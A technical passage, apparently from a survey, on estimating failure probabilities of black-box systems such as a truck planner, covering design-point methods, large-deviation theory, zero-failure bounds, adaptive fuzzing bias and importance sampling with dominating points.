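With continuous disturbances, every exact sequence has probability zero, so one failure proves that the failure probability is above zero only if nearby sequences also fail and the disturbance model gives them some probability. The robustness score can help show that nearby sequences fail. In the one-number example, the falsifier's answer of 6.3 has a robustness of −2.3, and robustness changes by the same amount as x, so every x between 4 and 8.6 must fail. That interval contains practically the whole failure probability, so in this case an arbitrary failure and knowledge of how robustness changes with x are enough to calculate the failure probability almost exactly.

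The fact about the system is hard to establish. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, proves that if the basic statements in the specification are smooth enough, a small change in the trajectory changes the robustness by at most a proportionate amount. The tester also needs to know that a small change in the disturbances changes the trajectory only slightly. Few black boxes come with such a guarantee, and a planner that switches between driving modes may well violate it. With many disturbances, the resulting bound would also be tiny, as the small balls in the earlier table show.

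### Flat and curved boundaries

Structural engineers have long estimated failure probabilities from the most likely failure, which they call the design point. They first rescale the disturbances to independent standard normal ones. The design point is then the failing point nearest to the origin, and its distance is written β. The first-order reliability method replaces the true boundary of the failure region with a flat one through that point. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, give the resulting estimate:

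P_fail ≈ Φ(−β),

where Φ(−β) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below −β.

The formula is exact in any number of dimensions if the boundary is flat. The 16-step version of the one-number example has a flat boundary because failure depends only on the sum of the disturbances. Its most likely failure, with every disturbance equal to 1, lies at a distance of √16 = 4, so the failure probability is Φ(−4), or 3.17 in 100,000. An engineer who knew that the boundary was flat could calculate the failure probability from the result of a successful AST search.

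If the boundary is curved, the estimate needs a correction. Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020), in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, derive one for boundaries that are smooth near the most likely failure:

P_fail ≈ Φ(−β) × (1 + βκ₁)^(−1/2) × (1 + βκ₂)^(−1/2) × …

Each κ is the curvature of the boundary in one direction. It is positive where the boundary bends away from the origin, which makes failures rarer, and negative where it bends around the origin.

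The three systems at the start of this section show how far the correction can be trusted:

- For the line, κ is 0 and the answer is exact.
- For the disc, κ is 10 and the formula gives about 5 in a million, more than four times the true value. It replaces the disc with a parabola that never closes, and so counts failures that do not exist.
- For the circle, κ is −1/4 and the formula divides by zero. Tong and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the boundary to bend less sharply than a circle around the origin.

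Even a slight curvature can require a large correction when there are many dimensions. With β = 4 and a curvature of −1/8, the correction is a factor of 1.4 for two disturbances and about 720 for 20 disturbances with the same curvature in all 19 directions.

Tong and colleagues tested both estimates on a simplified model of tsunamis off Japan, in which an earthquake moves 20 sections of a fault by random amounts and failure means a high average wave near the shore. The flat-boundary estimate was lower than a Monte Carlo estimate from 100,000 runs, and the curved-boundary estimate was closer to it. The search for the most likely failure took 24 optimisation steps for an event with a probability of about 1 in 800, and only 32 for one with a probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

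That saving is impressive, but the model suited the method. It was only moderately nonlinear, it provided gradients, and only about five directions had enough curvature to matter. Monte Carlo sampling could check the estimates only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

A correct failure probability does not show what the failures are like. Broccardo and Royset give an example in which two loads on the same structure each cause failure in about 2.5 of every 10,000 cases. One load has a heavier tail, so when it causes failure, it tends to exceed the structure's strength by more. The design point does not show this difference, because it lies on the edge of the failure region.

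### When the noise is small

Large-deviation theory gives a more general link between the most likely failure and the failure probability, but a weaker one. It describes what happens as the noise shrinks towards zero. Multiply every disturbance by √ε, where ε is a small positive number. Renganathan shows that, for many specifications in temporal logic,

P_fail = exp(−(I + o(1)) / ε),

where I is the lowest cost of any failing path and o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as ε approaches zero. For standard normal disturbances, the cost is half the squared distance from the origin. The path with the lowest cost is the most likely failure, so a perfect search would find I.

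The disc, the line and the circle all have I = 4²/2 = 8. At the original noise level, where ε = 1, the leading term gives exp(−8), or 3.4 in 10,000. This is exactly right for the circle, about 11 times too high for the line and about 300 times too high for the disc. The theory still holds for all three, because these differences are part of the o(1) term, which goes to zero as the noise shrinks. *Sharp Asymptotic Estimates for Expectations, Probabilities, and Mean First Passage Times* (2021) calls the missing multiplier the "prefactor", which depends on how paths vary around the most likely one.

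One of Renganathan's examples shows the effect of the multiplier. A signal drifts at random and may reach a given limit before a deadline. Its most likely path to the limit is a straight line that arrives exactly at the deadline. If the limit is four standard deviations of the signal's final position from its starting point, the exact probability of reaching it is 6.3 in 100,000. This is twice the answer to the one-number example because the signal can also touch the limit early and fall back before the deadline. The leading term alone is about five times too high.

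With many disturbances, the leading term is not much use unless the noise is extremely small. If the noise in the 20-dimensional sphere example is reduced to a tenth of its original size, the true probability is about exp(−753), and the leading term gives exp(−800). The leading term's exponent is within about 6% of the true one, but its probability is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

The leading term can also be wrong altogether. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) gives conditions under which it is right, in a version of the theory where the failure threshold rises while the noise stays the same. The whole failure region should lie beyond the flat boundary that touches it at the most likely failure. Otherwise, failures elsewhere that are individually less likely can together make up most of the failure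 probability. The region must also not become too thin around the most likely failure as the threshold rises.

Convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, are the easiest case. Honnappa, Pasupathy and Jaiswal (2018), in *Dominating Points of Gaussian Extremes*, prove that a single point determines the exponent for normally distributed disturbances if the failure region is convex, has some volume and has at least one extreme point (a point that does not lie between two others in the region). The disc meets these conditions. The line system's failure region has no extreme point, because its boundary is an endless straight line, and the outside of the circle is not convex, but the exponent is still right for both.

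All of these results assume that the search has found the most likely failure in the whole space, or all of the most likely failures if several tie. For example, the pendulum is equally likely to fall left or right, and missing one of these failures halves the estimate.

Breitung's *Is it time to adjust the sails?* gives an example with a worse error. The system has two disturbances and two failure regions, whose nearest points are 5 and 6 from the origin by his formulas. Near the origin, the safety score falls toward the more distant region. Subset simulation, the splitting method described earlier, followed the score there and missed the nearer region. An estimate based on the region it found would be several hundred times too low. A falsifier or an AST search guided by the same score could make the same mistake.

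None of these shortcuts would suit the truck planner well. Its safety overrides and separate driving modes probably make the boundary of its failure region irregular, and each run contains many disturbances. Diffusion-based sampling also found collisions in the same scenario that were more likely than the ones AST found.

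## What follows when a search finds no failure?

If N independent runs drawn from the disturbance model all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N. No such bound follows from N passing runs chosen by an optimiser, unless the tester knows more about the system or the search.

### Zero failures in Monte Carlo runs

Suppose each run fails with probability P. A single run passes with probability 1 − P, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − P)^N. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define a program's reliability in this way, as its chance of surviving N runs. The 95% bound is the value of P at which N passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

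(1 − P)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − P) = −2.996. For small P, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so P ≈ 3/N. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The truck planner described earlier had no collisions in 2,000 Monte Carlo runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 670 on its probability of a collision per run.

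Corso and colleagues give a different formula for the same situation, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr[P ≥ p₀] ≤ 2 exp(−2 N p₀²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and p₀ to 1 in 10,000 gives N = ln(40) / (2p₀²), or about 184 million runs. At one run per second, that would take almost six years, compared with a little over eight hours for the 30,000 runs that the 3/N rule requires. With 30,000 passing runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.78%. It is much weaker here because it covers the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, however much that quantity varies. When failures are rare, the outcome varies very little from run to run, and the 3/N rule makes use of that.

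The 95% describes the procedure. If the true probability were above the bound, all N runs would pass less than 5% of the time. Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, in which the tester starts with a belief about P and updates it after each run. If the tester starts by treating every value of P as equally likely, the bound is practically the same, and the tester can read it as a 95% probability that P is below it.

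A system can easily fail a test of a bound that it actually meets. In the one-number example, the failure probability of 3.17 in 100,000 is well below the bound of 1 in 10,000, yet the chance that all 30,000 runs pass is only 39%. To have a 90% chance of passing all 30,000, a system needs a failure probability of about 1 in 285,000, which is 28 times lower than the bound.

### Zero failures in a search

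This derivation does not apply to an optimiser's steps, because they are not drawn from p(x) and each depends on earlier results. Suppose x may range from −10 to 10 and the robustness is 11 − x, except that the system also fails when x lies between −1.1 and −1.0. An optimiser that starts at 0 and moves in the direction that lowers the robustness will reach 10 and stay there. All its runs pass, whether it takes a hundred steps or a million, and they would be the same if the failing interval did not exist. Under the standard normal disturbance model, this system fails in 2.3% of runs, and about 130 Monte Carlo runs would have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

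Something similar happened in the 2026 falsification competition, where no tool found the steam condenser's known failures.

Most guarantees for search methods apply only in the limit. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) note in *Part-X* that global optimisers eventually reach the lowest robustness but often need a very large number of simulations. Tree search also converges only with unlimited time, and only if it keeps adding new random seeds at every point it visits. Testers therefore cannot use either guarantee to decide what to conclude after 2,000 runs without a failure.

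Uniform random sampling is an exception. If a failure region takes up a share v of the permitted range, N uniform samples all miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. The 3/N rule therefore gives an upper bound on the share of the range that fails, which equals the failure probability only if every permitted disturbance is equally likely.

### Measuring how much a search has covered

A tester can also measure how well the completed runs cover the space of possible disturbances, and Corso and colleagues describe two ways to do so. **Dispersion** is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space without containing a tested point. **Star discrepancy** is the largest difference, over all parts of the space, between a part's share of the runs and its share of the volume.

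If the tester knows how fast robustness can change, the dispersion of a set of passing runs can be used to prove that a region contains no failures. In the one-number example, robustness changes by exactly as much as x. Suppose the tester runs x = −2, 0 and 2, and the lowest robustness is 2. Every point between −3 and 3 is within 1 of a tested point, so the robustness is at least 1 throughout that interval. The disturbance model puts 0.27% of its probability outside the interval, so the failure probability is at most 0.27%. A Monte Carlo tester would need about 1,100 passing runs to reach the same bound.

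This saving disappears in high dimensions. With 20 disturbances, trying three values of each takes 3.5 billion runs and still leaves some points 4.5 away from the nearest test. People testing a black box also rarely know how fast robustness can change.

Star discrepancy needs no such knowledge, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If it is 0.1 and no run has failed, no failure region of the shapes considered can fill more than a tenth of the space. This again limits the region's volume, not its probability. For example, when x ranges from −10 to 10, the values from 4 upwards fill 30% of the range but have a probability of 3.17 in 100,000.

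For long runs, testers sometimes instead measure coverage over the states that the simulator visits. Many states may be unreachable, in which case coverage never gets close to 100%. One workaround, described by Corso and colleagues, is to stop when extra runs barely increase coverage. But coverage can also stop growing because the search is stuck, even when there are reachable states it hasn't visited.

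*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to find more kinds of failure in a target system that is expensive to test, such as a real robot. It also uses a cheap proxy for the target, such as a simulator. The method fits a model to the few target results and corrects the model's predictions with proxy results from similar scenarios. In each round, it selects scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones it predicts will fail, and spreads the next batch of target tests across them.

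They report finding up to twice as many failures as competing methods, although most of the differences in their tables are smaller. On a driving task with 170 target tests, about 32% of the tested scenarios were failures, compared with 21–23% for random sampling. On a four-legged robot with 30 tests, 60% were failures, compared with 50% for an earlier method called BAMS. The most severe failures made up 20% of the tests, compared with none for BAMS, but this comparison is based on only two repetitions.

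A further experiment, on camera perception in driving, shows how coverage and failure-finding can conflict:

| Version of the method | Share of tests that failed | Share with severe failures | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Seeks only unfamiliar scenarios | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Seeks only predicted failures | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |

The version with the best coverage found the fewest failures overall. The coverage score also can't help a tester whose search found nothing, because Parashar and colleagues calculate it from the distances between discovered failures. Their method doesn't estimate or bound the failure probability.

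### A statistical model of the untested regions

Pedrielli and colleagues set out to answer the question of what a tester may conclude when the simulation budget runs out without a failure. Their algorithm, Part-X, divides the permitted range into boxes and predicts the robustness inside each one:

1. **Sample.** In the study's aircraft test, the algorithm runs 30 simulations in a box, fits a Gaussian process to the robustness scores, and adds 10 simulations where the model suggests that robustness may be lowest.
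2. **Label.** If the model's whole range of plausible values in the box is above zero, the algorithm labels the box safe. If the whole range is below zero, it labels the box failing.
3. **Divide.** It cuts any undecided box in two and repeats the process, down to a minimum size.
4. **Check.** It continues to run some simulations in the labelled boxes and withdraws a label that no longer fits.

The output is an estimate of the share of the range that fails and a map of where the failures are. The accompanying theorems assume that the robustness is bounded and smooth within separate regions, that the first samples in each box give a model that passes a standard check of its predictions, and that the Gaussian process's settings are known. In practice, the program estimates some of those settings from the same simulations.

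The theorems limit how much of the range Part-X mislabels, but the limit holds with a probability that shrinks as boxes accumulate. Each labelled box contributes a factor of 1 − δ, where

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n.

Here n is the number of simulations in the box, α is a chosen significance level, and p is a probability taken from the model. With n = 40 and α = 0.05, δ is at least 0.28. After ten such boxes, the guaranteed probability is at most about 3.5%, so the theorems guarantee very little unless each box has many more simulations.

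The practical test used the F-16 ground-collision avoidance system. Three starting angles could vary, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Pedrielli and colleagues repeated each search 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per search.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random searches that found a failure | Part-X's estimate of the failing share, per million (95% interval) |
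|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 (671 to 702) |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 (0 to 12) |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 (0 to 9.3) |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 (0 to 8.8) |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 (0 to 0.048) |

Failures exist at 2,338.4 feet, but random sampling and 46 of the 50 Part-X searches found none. The worst run from that altitude ended 0.04 feet below the ground, while the worst run from 2,338.5 feet cleared it by 0.06 feet. Part-X's estimates for the two altitudes are almost identical. An engineer can learn from them that the failing share is tiny, but not whether any failure exists.

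At 2,350 feet, all 50 searches together used at most 250,000 simulations. If that many uniform random runs all passed, the 3/N rule would give an upper limit of 12 per million on the failing share, 250 times the limit from Part-X. Part-X's limit is lower because its statistical model assumes that robustness varies smoothly between the tested points. That assumption seems reasonable for an aircraft that cleared the ground by more than 11 feet in every run, but less so for systems such as the competition's gearbox, where Part-X's upper limit of zero was wrong.

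### Testing to find bugs or to measure reliability

Software engineers argued about the same choice long before it arose for self-driving cars. Frankl and colleagues call the two approaches debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester picks the inputs most likely to expose a bug, whereas an operational tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in use, as in Monte Carlo sampling.

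Supporters of operational testing argue that it tends to find the most frequent failures first, so that repairs go where they matter most, and that it measures the reliability of the resulting software. Cleanroom, a software development method, generally leaves out debug testing. Supporters of debug testing reply that a skilled tester can find failures that operational testing would almost never reach. According to Frankl and colleagues, experienced developers of software such as flight controls were deeply disturbed by the idea of giving up debug testing. Neither side had convincing evidence from real projects.

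Frankl and colleagues therefore compared the approaches mathematically, by asking how reliable a program would be after T tests if engineers repaired every failure they found. Suppose the program has a single failure region, which operational inputs hit with probability q and debug tests hit with probability d. The expected failure probability afterwards is

q(1 − d)^T after debug testing, and q(1 − q)^T after operational testing.

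Debug testing is better exactly when d, the chance that a debug test hits the failure region, is greater than q, the chance that an operational test does. In the one-number example, q is 3.17 in 100,000. If d is one half, ten debug tests reduce the expected failure probability to about 3 in 100 million, while ten operational tests leave it almost unchanged.

When a program has several failure regions, a testing method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than a method that finds fewer. Suppose one region has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 million, and that debug tests often hit the second but never the first. After 1,000 debug tests, engineers have almost certainly repaired the second region, but the program still fails about once in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 operational tests instead, they have a 63% chance of finding and repairing the first region,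 so the expected failure probability falls to about 3.7 in 10,000.

The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works. Even so, it shows how much evidence a search without failures provides. If the tester knew that each test had at least a 50% chance of hitting any failure region that existed, ten passes would be strong evidence that there was none. But this chance, d, depends on where the failures are, which the tester is trying to find out. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing may be the only practical way to improve an already very reliable program, but that it cannot demonstrate how reliable the program has become. Only operational testing can do that, and for extremely low failure probabilities it would take an infeasible number of runs.

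### Why adaptive fuzzing biases the remaining risk

The argument resumed with fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. A blackbox fuzzer ignores earlier results when it generates inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps inputs that reached new parts of the code and makes small changes to them, so it adapts to earlier results as a falsifier does.

After a campaign without a crash, the residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain how testers can bound this risk without having seen a bug. It is at most the probability that the next input reveals anything new, including a new piece of code. The Good–Turing estimator estimates this upper bound by dividing the number of pieces of code reached exactly once by the number of inputs. If 10,000 inputs reached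 20 pieces exactly once each, the estimate is 0.2%.

The estimate assumes independent inputs from a fixed distribution. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) accepts this assumption for blackbox fuzzers but not for search-based testing, where the chance of finding a bug is supposed to rise as the search learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. They found that blackbox estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk left after a greybox campaign. An engineer who relies on these estimators may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

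The estimators may still be worth using despite their bias. *STADS* (2018), which introduced this statistical approach to fuzzing, reports that the bias shrank during a 48-hour campaign and argues that it vanishes in the limit, because a fuzzer changes little when it is discovering little. This argument is compatible with concern about bias at the moment an engineer decides to stop, because it applies to an endless campaign.

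In Lee and Böhme's 24-hour greybox campaigns on eight programs, one existing estimator underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average, even though it was designed for greybox fuzzing. Another overestimated the chance by a factor of about 70, and Lee and Böhme's improved version of that second estimator overestimated it by about 33. Underestimates can lead engineers to release unsafe software, while overestimates waste computing time.

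Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply only to the inputs the fuzzer generates. To turn it into a failure probability in operation, a tester would still need to know how often users give the program each input.

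## How can a most-likely failure be used to start a probability estimate?

Once a search has found a failure, engineers know one place where the system fails, and they can use it to choose a proposal for importance sampling. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Search** for the most likely failure, for example with adaptive stress testing.
2. **Centre** a proposal on it. If the disturbance model is a normal distribution, the simplest choice is to keep its spread and move its mean to the failure.
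3. **Freeze** the proposal.
4. **Draw** fresh, independent runs from the proposal and simulate them.
5. **Weight** the failing runs to obtain the importance-sampling estimate.

The search affects only the choice of proposal. A poor centre makes the estimate less precise, but the weights still correct for it on average.

### Why a tester cannot count the search's own runs

If a tester draws runs from the disturbance model, stops at the first failure, and reports one failure in n runs, the reported probability in the one-number example is on average about ten times too high, even though nothing steers the runs toward failure. The error comes from failures that happen early by chance. For instance, a failure on the tenth run gives an estimate of 10%.

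Falsifiers and adaptive stress testing add a larger error because they steer runs towards failure, and most optimisers have no known proposal density from which to calculate correcting weights. A neural-network adversary has a known density, so SPAIS can reuse the adversary's training runs. But those runs depend on one another, so the usual standard error does not apply. New runs drawn from a fixed proposal avoid this problem.

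### What a tree search has to record

A seed-based tree search returns a list of random seeds, but a proposal must be centred on disturbance values. The simulator that Lee and colleagues describe returns the density of each disturbance but not its value, and two values can have the same density. In the one-number example, 4 and −4 both have a density of 0.000134.

Before the result can serve as a centre, the search (or a replay of its saved seeds) has to record:

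- the value of every disturbance at every time step;
- the mean and spread of the disturbance model at that step, if they depend on the state, so that the tester can apply the same shift, in standard deviations, to a run that takes a different course;
- the step at which the run failed, because the proposal has no reason to shift any disturbance after that.

The simulator must also accept disturbances from the shifted distribution, and the tester must be able to compute their densities under both p and q.

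### How many runs the estimate needs

In the one-number example, let the proposal be a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation 1. The weight of a run is then

w(x) = exp(−cx + c²/2).

The precision of the estimate depends on the second moment, which is the average squared weight when passing runs count as zero:

E_q[ 1{x ≥ 4} w(x)² ] = ∫ p(x) w(x) dx, taken from 4 upwards, = exp(c²) Φ(−(4 + c)).

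The first step uses q(x)w(x) = p(x). The second works because multiplying a standard normal density by exp(−cx) moves its mean to −c and scales its total mass by a known factor.

For c = 4, the second moment is 8.89 million × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by the squared failure probability gives 5.51, and subtracting 1 gives 4.51. The relative error of an estimate from N runs is √(4.51/N), which falls to 10% at about 450 runs. For c = 6.3, the arbitrary failure that a falsifier might return, the same calculation gives 59.6 instead of 4.51.

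| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6.3 | 99% | 6,000 |

The proposal that produces the most failures is not the best one. Half of the failures in operation lie between 4 and 4.16. About 6% of runs fall in that range when the proposal is centred at 4, but only about 0.5% do when it is centred at 6.3.

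An inaccurate centre increases the number of runs needed far more when each run has many disturbances. In the 16-step version of the example, the most likely failure has every disturbance equal to 1, and a proposal centred there again needs about 450 runs. A tree search that stops early might return 16 disturbances that average 1 but scatter around it. If the squared deviations from 1 sum to v, the second moment is exp(v) times as large. With v = 1, the estimate needs about 1,400 runs. Ordinary noise would give a v of about 15, which would require about 1.8 billion runs, more than 500 times as many as Monte Carlo sampling.

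A tester should therefore refine the failure before using it as a centre. An ordinary optimiser can start from the recorded disturbances and make them more likely as long as the run still fails.

### A second failure region

Suppose the system also fails when x is −4.2 or less. The new region has a probability of 1.33 in 100,000, which brings the total to 4.50 in 100,000. The most likely failure is still x = 4, so a perfect search would return the same centre.

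The estimate from that centre settles near 3.17 in 100,000, about 30% too low. With 450 runs, the tester would typically report 3.17 with a standard error of 0.32. With 45,000 runs, the standard error would shrink to 0.03, and the true value would be more than 40 standard errors above the estimate.

This is an extreme case of the under-coverage described earlier. The proposal produces a value below −4.2 only about once in 8 million billion runs. For a sample of 450, the true relative error, which includes those runs, is about 2 million, but the estimate from the sample is 0.1.

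The data would almost certainly be the same if the second region did not exist, because every run would still land near 4, pass or fail as before, and get the same weight. No check that uses only these runs can therefore distinguish a system with the second region from one without it. This includes checks of the standard error, the largest weight and the agreement between repetitions.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. In their theorem, the system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. If the number of runs grows only polynomially in γ, then as γ grows, the estimate concentrates around the probability of the upper region alone, and the relative error computed from the sample stays modest. The example above is the case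 γ = 4 and k = 1.05.

The effect also appeared in a test with two disturbances and two important failure regions. A cross-entropy method that fitted a single normal distribution found only one of the regions and estimated about half the true probability, with an apparent relative error below 5% in most cases. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low.

If the tester knows about both regions, the proposal can cover them by drawing half its runs from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4.2. This takes about 550 runs for a 10% relative error. The weight of each run must use the density of the whole mixture.

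A wide proposal can help a tester who does not know about the second region. The normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, from the section on estimation, reaches both regions and needs about 2,100 runs. But every independent direction that does not affect failure multiplies its second moment by 2.9. In a two-sided version of the 16-step example, it would need about 16 billion runs.

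Mixing in Monte Carlo runs to limit the weights is safer but slow. Even when half of the runs are Monte Carlo runs, a failure below −4.2 appears only about once in 150,000 runs.

### Dominating points

How many centres does a proposal need? The classical answer uses dominating points, the locally most likely failures that together govern the probability of a rare event. For standard normal disturbances, take a failing point a and draw the flat boundary through it at right angles to the line from the origin. A set of such points is a dominating set if three conditions hold:

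- every failure lies on or beyond the boundary of at least one point in the set;
- each point is the most likely failure on or beyond its own boundary;
- the set no longer covers every failure if any point is removed.

The boundary matters because it limits the weights. When the proposal has its centre at a, the weight of a run is

w(x) = exp(−|a|²/2) × exp(−a · (x − a)).

If x lies on or beyond the boundary, a · (x − a) is zero or positive, so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). If x lies on the near side, the second factor can be very large, as it is for failures below −4.2 when the centre is 4. With r equally weighted centres that cover all the failures, the weight of a failing run is at most r times exp(−|a|²/2), where a is a centre that covers that run.

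A convex failure region has only one dominating point. For other shapes, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, find the points with a cutting-plane search:

1. Find the most likely failure.
2. Exclude everything on or beyond its boundary.
3. Find the most likely failure in the remaining space, and exclude everything on or beyond that boundary too.
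4. Repeat until no failures remain.

In the two-region example, the search finds 4 and removes everything from 4 upwards. It then finds −4.2, removes everything below it, and stops. The proposal is an equally weighted mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on each point.

The method requires solving each search exactly. A neural network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, is piecewise linear. Using a binary variable for each unit to record which case applies, the search can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. Searches over random forests, which combine many decision trees, can be written in a similar way. If the solver proves that no solution remains, the list of dominating points is complete.

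The accompanying theorem assumes normally distributed disturbances and a piecewise-linear predictor whose output can exceed any threshold γ. It defines failure as an output above γ. Then, as γ grows, the second moment divided by the squared failure probability grows at most polynomially, while the failure probability shrinks exponentially. A corollary extends this to mixtures of normal distributions. In a small test on a random forest, the relative error roughly doubled as failures became rarer, while it rose eightfold with a proposal that sampled uniformly.

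The theorem does not cover a black-box planner, because the solver needs the network's weights. A tester can train a network to imitate the planner and search that network instead, but a complete list of the imitation's failure regions may still omit one of the planner's.

### Are all the dominating points necessary?

Finding every dominating point can be impractical. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) needed a week to find the first 100 for a small network that classifies handwritten digits under pixel noise. They argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that a proposal often needs only the most likely points.

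The opposing advice goes back to a 1997 paper by Glasserman and Wang, *Counterexamples in Importance Sampling for Large Deviations Probabilities*. In the main example that Bai and colleagues take from it, each run adds up m independent random numbers, each with a mean of 0.5. The run fails if the sum is above 1.5m or below −1.5m. If the proposal is shifted only towards the upper limit, the estimator's second moment grows without bound as m increases, even though the failure probability falls to zero. The estimator is therefore very bad by the usual variance criterion.

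Bai and colleagues do not dispute that calculation, but they object to using variance as the criterion, because the enormous variance comes from runs that a sample of ordinary size never contains. They propose instead to check whether an estimate from a moderate number of runs is close to the true value with high probability, a property they call probabilistic efficiency.

Their main theorem shows that, as failures become rarer, the relative error of such an estimate tends to zero with probability approaching one even if the proposal leaves out the less likely dominating points. It requires:

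- light-tailed disturbances, in a standard large-deviation setting where the failure probability falls exponentially;
- a finite number of dominating points;
- a proposal that includes every point tied for most likely;
- a number of runs that grows more slowly than any power of 1/P_fail.

The last condition is unusual because it sets an upper limit on the number of runs. With enough runs, one of them would land in a missing region and ruin the estimate.

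The theorem applies to the two-region example, but it describes a limit that practical tests may not come near. Let the system fail above t or below −1.05t, and put a single centre at t:

| t | Failure probability | Share that the estimate misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 13% |
| 8 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5% |

Bai and colleagues acknowledge this risk with a nearly identical example. The second region starts at −4.04, and a single centre at 4 gives an estimate about 46% too low. They consider this error arguably acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. That may be enough for rough screening, but the error is more than twice the 20% difference between ACAS X and TCAS on the LLCEM encounters.

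The successful experiments have two different explanations. Glasserman and Wang's example succeeded because the missing region is negligible. It contains 0.8% of the failure probability at m = 10 and about 2 parts in a million at m = 30.

A second experiment uses a random walk that fails if it crosses an upper limit within ten steps, which gives ten dominating points. At one noise level, the nine less likely points accounted for about 15% of the failure probability. The proposal with one centre still reached their regions in 39 of 10,000 runs, because they lie so close to the main one. In the one-number example, the region below −4.2 also contributes a non-negligible share of the failure probability, but it is too far from the main region for a proposal with one centre to reach.

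Adding a lower limit to the random walk creates a second, equally likely failure region. The table gives estimated failures per 100 million runs, with 95% confidence intervals, based on 10,000 runs at the same noise level.

| Failure | One centre | All dominating points |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the upper limit | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Crosses either limit | 9.4 ± 0.6 | 19.3 ± 2.4 |

In the first row, leaving out nine points makes the estimate more precise. In the second row, leaving points out halves the estimate, and the narrow interval makes it look more accurate than it is. The theorem does not cover the second case, because the two most likely points are tied and the proposal uses only one of them.

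For the digit classifier, the estimates were nearly the same with 1 centre as with 41, but at three of the four noise levels, the 95% intervals from a single centre contained the reference value in only 87–89% of repetitions.

The two positions are compatible because one concerns the variance over all possible samples and the other a typical sample. Neither gives a tester a way to tell from the runs alone whether an undiscovered region matters. Bai and colleagues say that using all the dominating points is still safer when a tester can find them, and they call for methods to detect underestimation.

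### Upper bounds from a trained classifier

Arief and colleagues' 2021 method, Deep-PrAE, instead aims for an upper bound on the failure probability, so that gaps in the tester's knowledge raise the result rather than lower it. It requires the failure region to be orthogonally monotone, meaning that if a run fails, any run whose disturbances are all at least as extreme in the same directions also fails.

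In the two-region example, suppose that runs at 3.9 and −4.1 both pass. If the condition holds on each side of zero, everything between those two values must also pass. Treating everything outside them as a failure gives an upper bound of 6.9 in 100,000, while the true probability is 4.50 in 100,000. A tester who never tried a negative value would have to treat all negative values as failures. The bound would then be slightly above 50%, which is too high to be useful but still does not understate the failure probability.

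With many disturbances, the method works in two stages:

1. **Learn the region.** A neural network learns to classify disturbances as passing or failing from an initial set of runs. The program then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it classifies as passing is also guaranteed to pass by the monotonicity condition.
2. **Estimate its probability.** The cutting-plane search finds the dominating points of the network's failing region. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of that region, using the network's classifications in place of further simulator runs.

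The first stage guarantees that the learned region contains every true failure if the condition holds. The second stage still has sampling error.

In one test, a simulated car follows another whose driver makes 15 random throttle changes in a minute. The network's failing region had 42 dominating points. Arief and colleagues report that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability is below 1 in 100 million, whereas Monte Carlo sampling would take 3.7 months. But they checked the monotonicity condition only by plotting slices through 5 of the 15 throttle changes, so the result is not a proven bound for the whole system.

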